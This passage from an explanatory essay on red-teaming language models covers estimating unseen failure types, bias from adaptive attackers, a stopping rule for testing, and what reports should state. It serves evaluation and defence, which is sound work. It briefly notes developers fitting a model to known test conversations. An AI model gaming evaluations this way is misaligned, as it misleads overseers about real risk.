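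Kaur recommends a related check for red teams that find nothing. The team should also attack two reference models, one known to have the dangerous ability and one that is acceptably safe. The dangerous model is needed because failing to find a fault means little unless the team normally finds it when it exists. If the team gets a harmful result from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a failed attack on a new model cuts the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the rate for acceptable models is 85 percent, the factor is only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never publish the real ones.

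### Why red-teaming breaks the assumptions

Good–Turing estimation requires independent draws from one population, and capture-recapture requires two independent searches of the same population. For the estimates to apply to users, that population must also be the target distribution. A random sample of conversations from different users comes close to meeting these conditions. Red-teaming usually violates them because attackers choose their next message based on the last reply.

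In Kaur's example, an expert sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the previous result. The whole sequence is one trial, and an independent repetition would need another tester who starts from the beginning without knowing what the first one tried. Automated attackers adapt too, and *CART* (2026) describes a system that uses each verdict to steer later tests toward promising kinds of risk while still testing uncertain ones.

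Adaptation can distort the estimate in either direction. An attacker who repeats what works, like the ones Tava trained, produces many failures of a few types. Fewer types then appear only once, so the missing mass looks small. An attacker who earns a bonus for every new type will find many types once each, so the missing mass looks large.

The effect isn't always serious. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied such estimates to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by sending it huge numbers of generated inputs. Although the fuzzer adapted to what it found, the estimates had fairly low bias over a combined 8.2 months of testing on six programs, and they became more accurate with more inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, and proposed corrected estimates. These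 results offer limited reassurance about human red teams, because a fuzzer can try millions of inputs, while a crowd may produce only a few thousand conversations.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the process that produced the conversations. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, s/n from a fuzzer describes what the fuzzer is likely to hit, and s/n from users describes what users are likely to meet. A low value from an attacking crowd means that the same crowd, with the same instructions, would probably find little more, but the insurer can't use it to predict what 70-year-old members will encounter.

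The evaluator can therefore calculate s/n from a random sample of ordinary conversations and treat each red team as a single observation. Suppose eight teams have found 60 types of failure, and 16 of those were found by just one team. Leaving out a team would lose two types on average, so a ninth team of the same kind should find about two new ones.

### A stopping rule

Evaluators can use the expected number of new failure types per team to decide when to stop testing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) discusses a similar rule for software, such as ending a search once it reaches fewer than ten new parts of the program in 15 minutes. With human testers, the evaluator can count the new failure types that each added group finds.

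It matters which group comes next. In this invented example, every group has ten people and holds 100 conversations:

| Group | Types found | New types | Total known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| English-speaking crowd | 22 | 9 | 33 |
| Second English-speaking crowd | 23 | 3 | 36 |
| Third English-speaking crowd | 20 | 1 | 37 |
| Vietnamese speakers | 21 | 12 | 49 |

After the fourth group, the search seemed to be over. It was nearly over only for people like those in the first four groups. A rule that guards against this mistake could have three parts:

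1. Before testing, fix the size of each group, its time and instructions, and the rule for sorting failures.
2. Recruit each new group from a language, profession or age group that earlier groups lacked, and don't show its members what others have found.
3. Stop when three groups in a row have each added fewer than two new types and no severe one, provided that the groups together include every kind of user the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.

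The evaluator should use judgment to set the numbers in the third part, based on how much harm a missed failure could do. The insurer could tolerate discovering a new way the model is long-winded, but should restart the count after discovering a new way it misses a heart attack. Severity needs a separate condition because s/n and capture-recapture treat all failure types alike.

The remaining risk may still matter when testing stops. If 100 independent conversations reveal no new type, new types could still appear in up to 3 percent of similar conversations, by the 3/n rule. If the money runs out before the stopping rule is met, the evaluator should report how many new types appeared in the last few groups. After launch, she can compare the known types with users' complaints, much as the STAR researchers did.

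### What to report

Readers can judge a test's coverage only if they know how the evaluator built it. A report on the test should include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sources | How many conversations came from staff, user records, crowds and language models, and from which dates |
| Testers | How many took part, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, their relevant backgrounds, and the smallest number who wrote half of the conversations |
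| Languages | Conversations and failures in each language, and whether native speakers wrote them or someone translated them |
| Instructions | The full text, including examples, assigned topics, time limits and rewards |
| Exclusions | Users, messages and topics left out, and combinations in the grid that stayed empty |
| Refresh policy | When new conversations replace old ones, which changes to the model trigger a new test, and which results remain comparable |
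| Hold-out policy | Which conversations stay secret, who keeps them and who has seen them |

The evaluator should also give exact counts and say what she counted. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one measure reported with both the number of harmful results and the number of trials. In that measure, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 prompts, or about 1.2 percent, led to a harmful reply. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of replies that were harmful.

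Evaluators need a policy for refreshing test conversations because the model and its users keep changing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that findings may no longer apply after an update. The insurer could repeat a fixed set of conversations after every update to see what changed, and test a fresh sample every three months to find new problems. It should report the two results separately, because a change in the fresh sample's failure rate may come from the new questions rather than the model.

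Developers who know the test conversations can fix those particular replies without fixing the underlying fault, and the hold-out policy protects against this. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test sets under restricted access. The insurer could do this on a small scale by choosing 20 percent of its conversations at random and keeping them secret from everyone who works on the assistant. If the assistant fails clearly more often on the secret conversations than on the others, the developers have probably fitted it to the test. When anyone uses a secret conversation to correct the assistant, that conversation moves to the open set and the evaluator has to collect a replacement.
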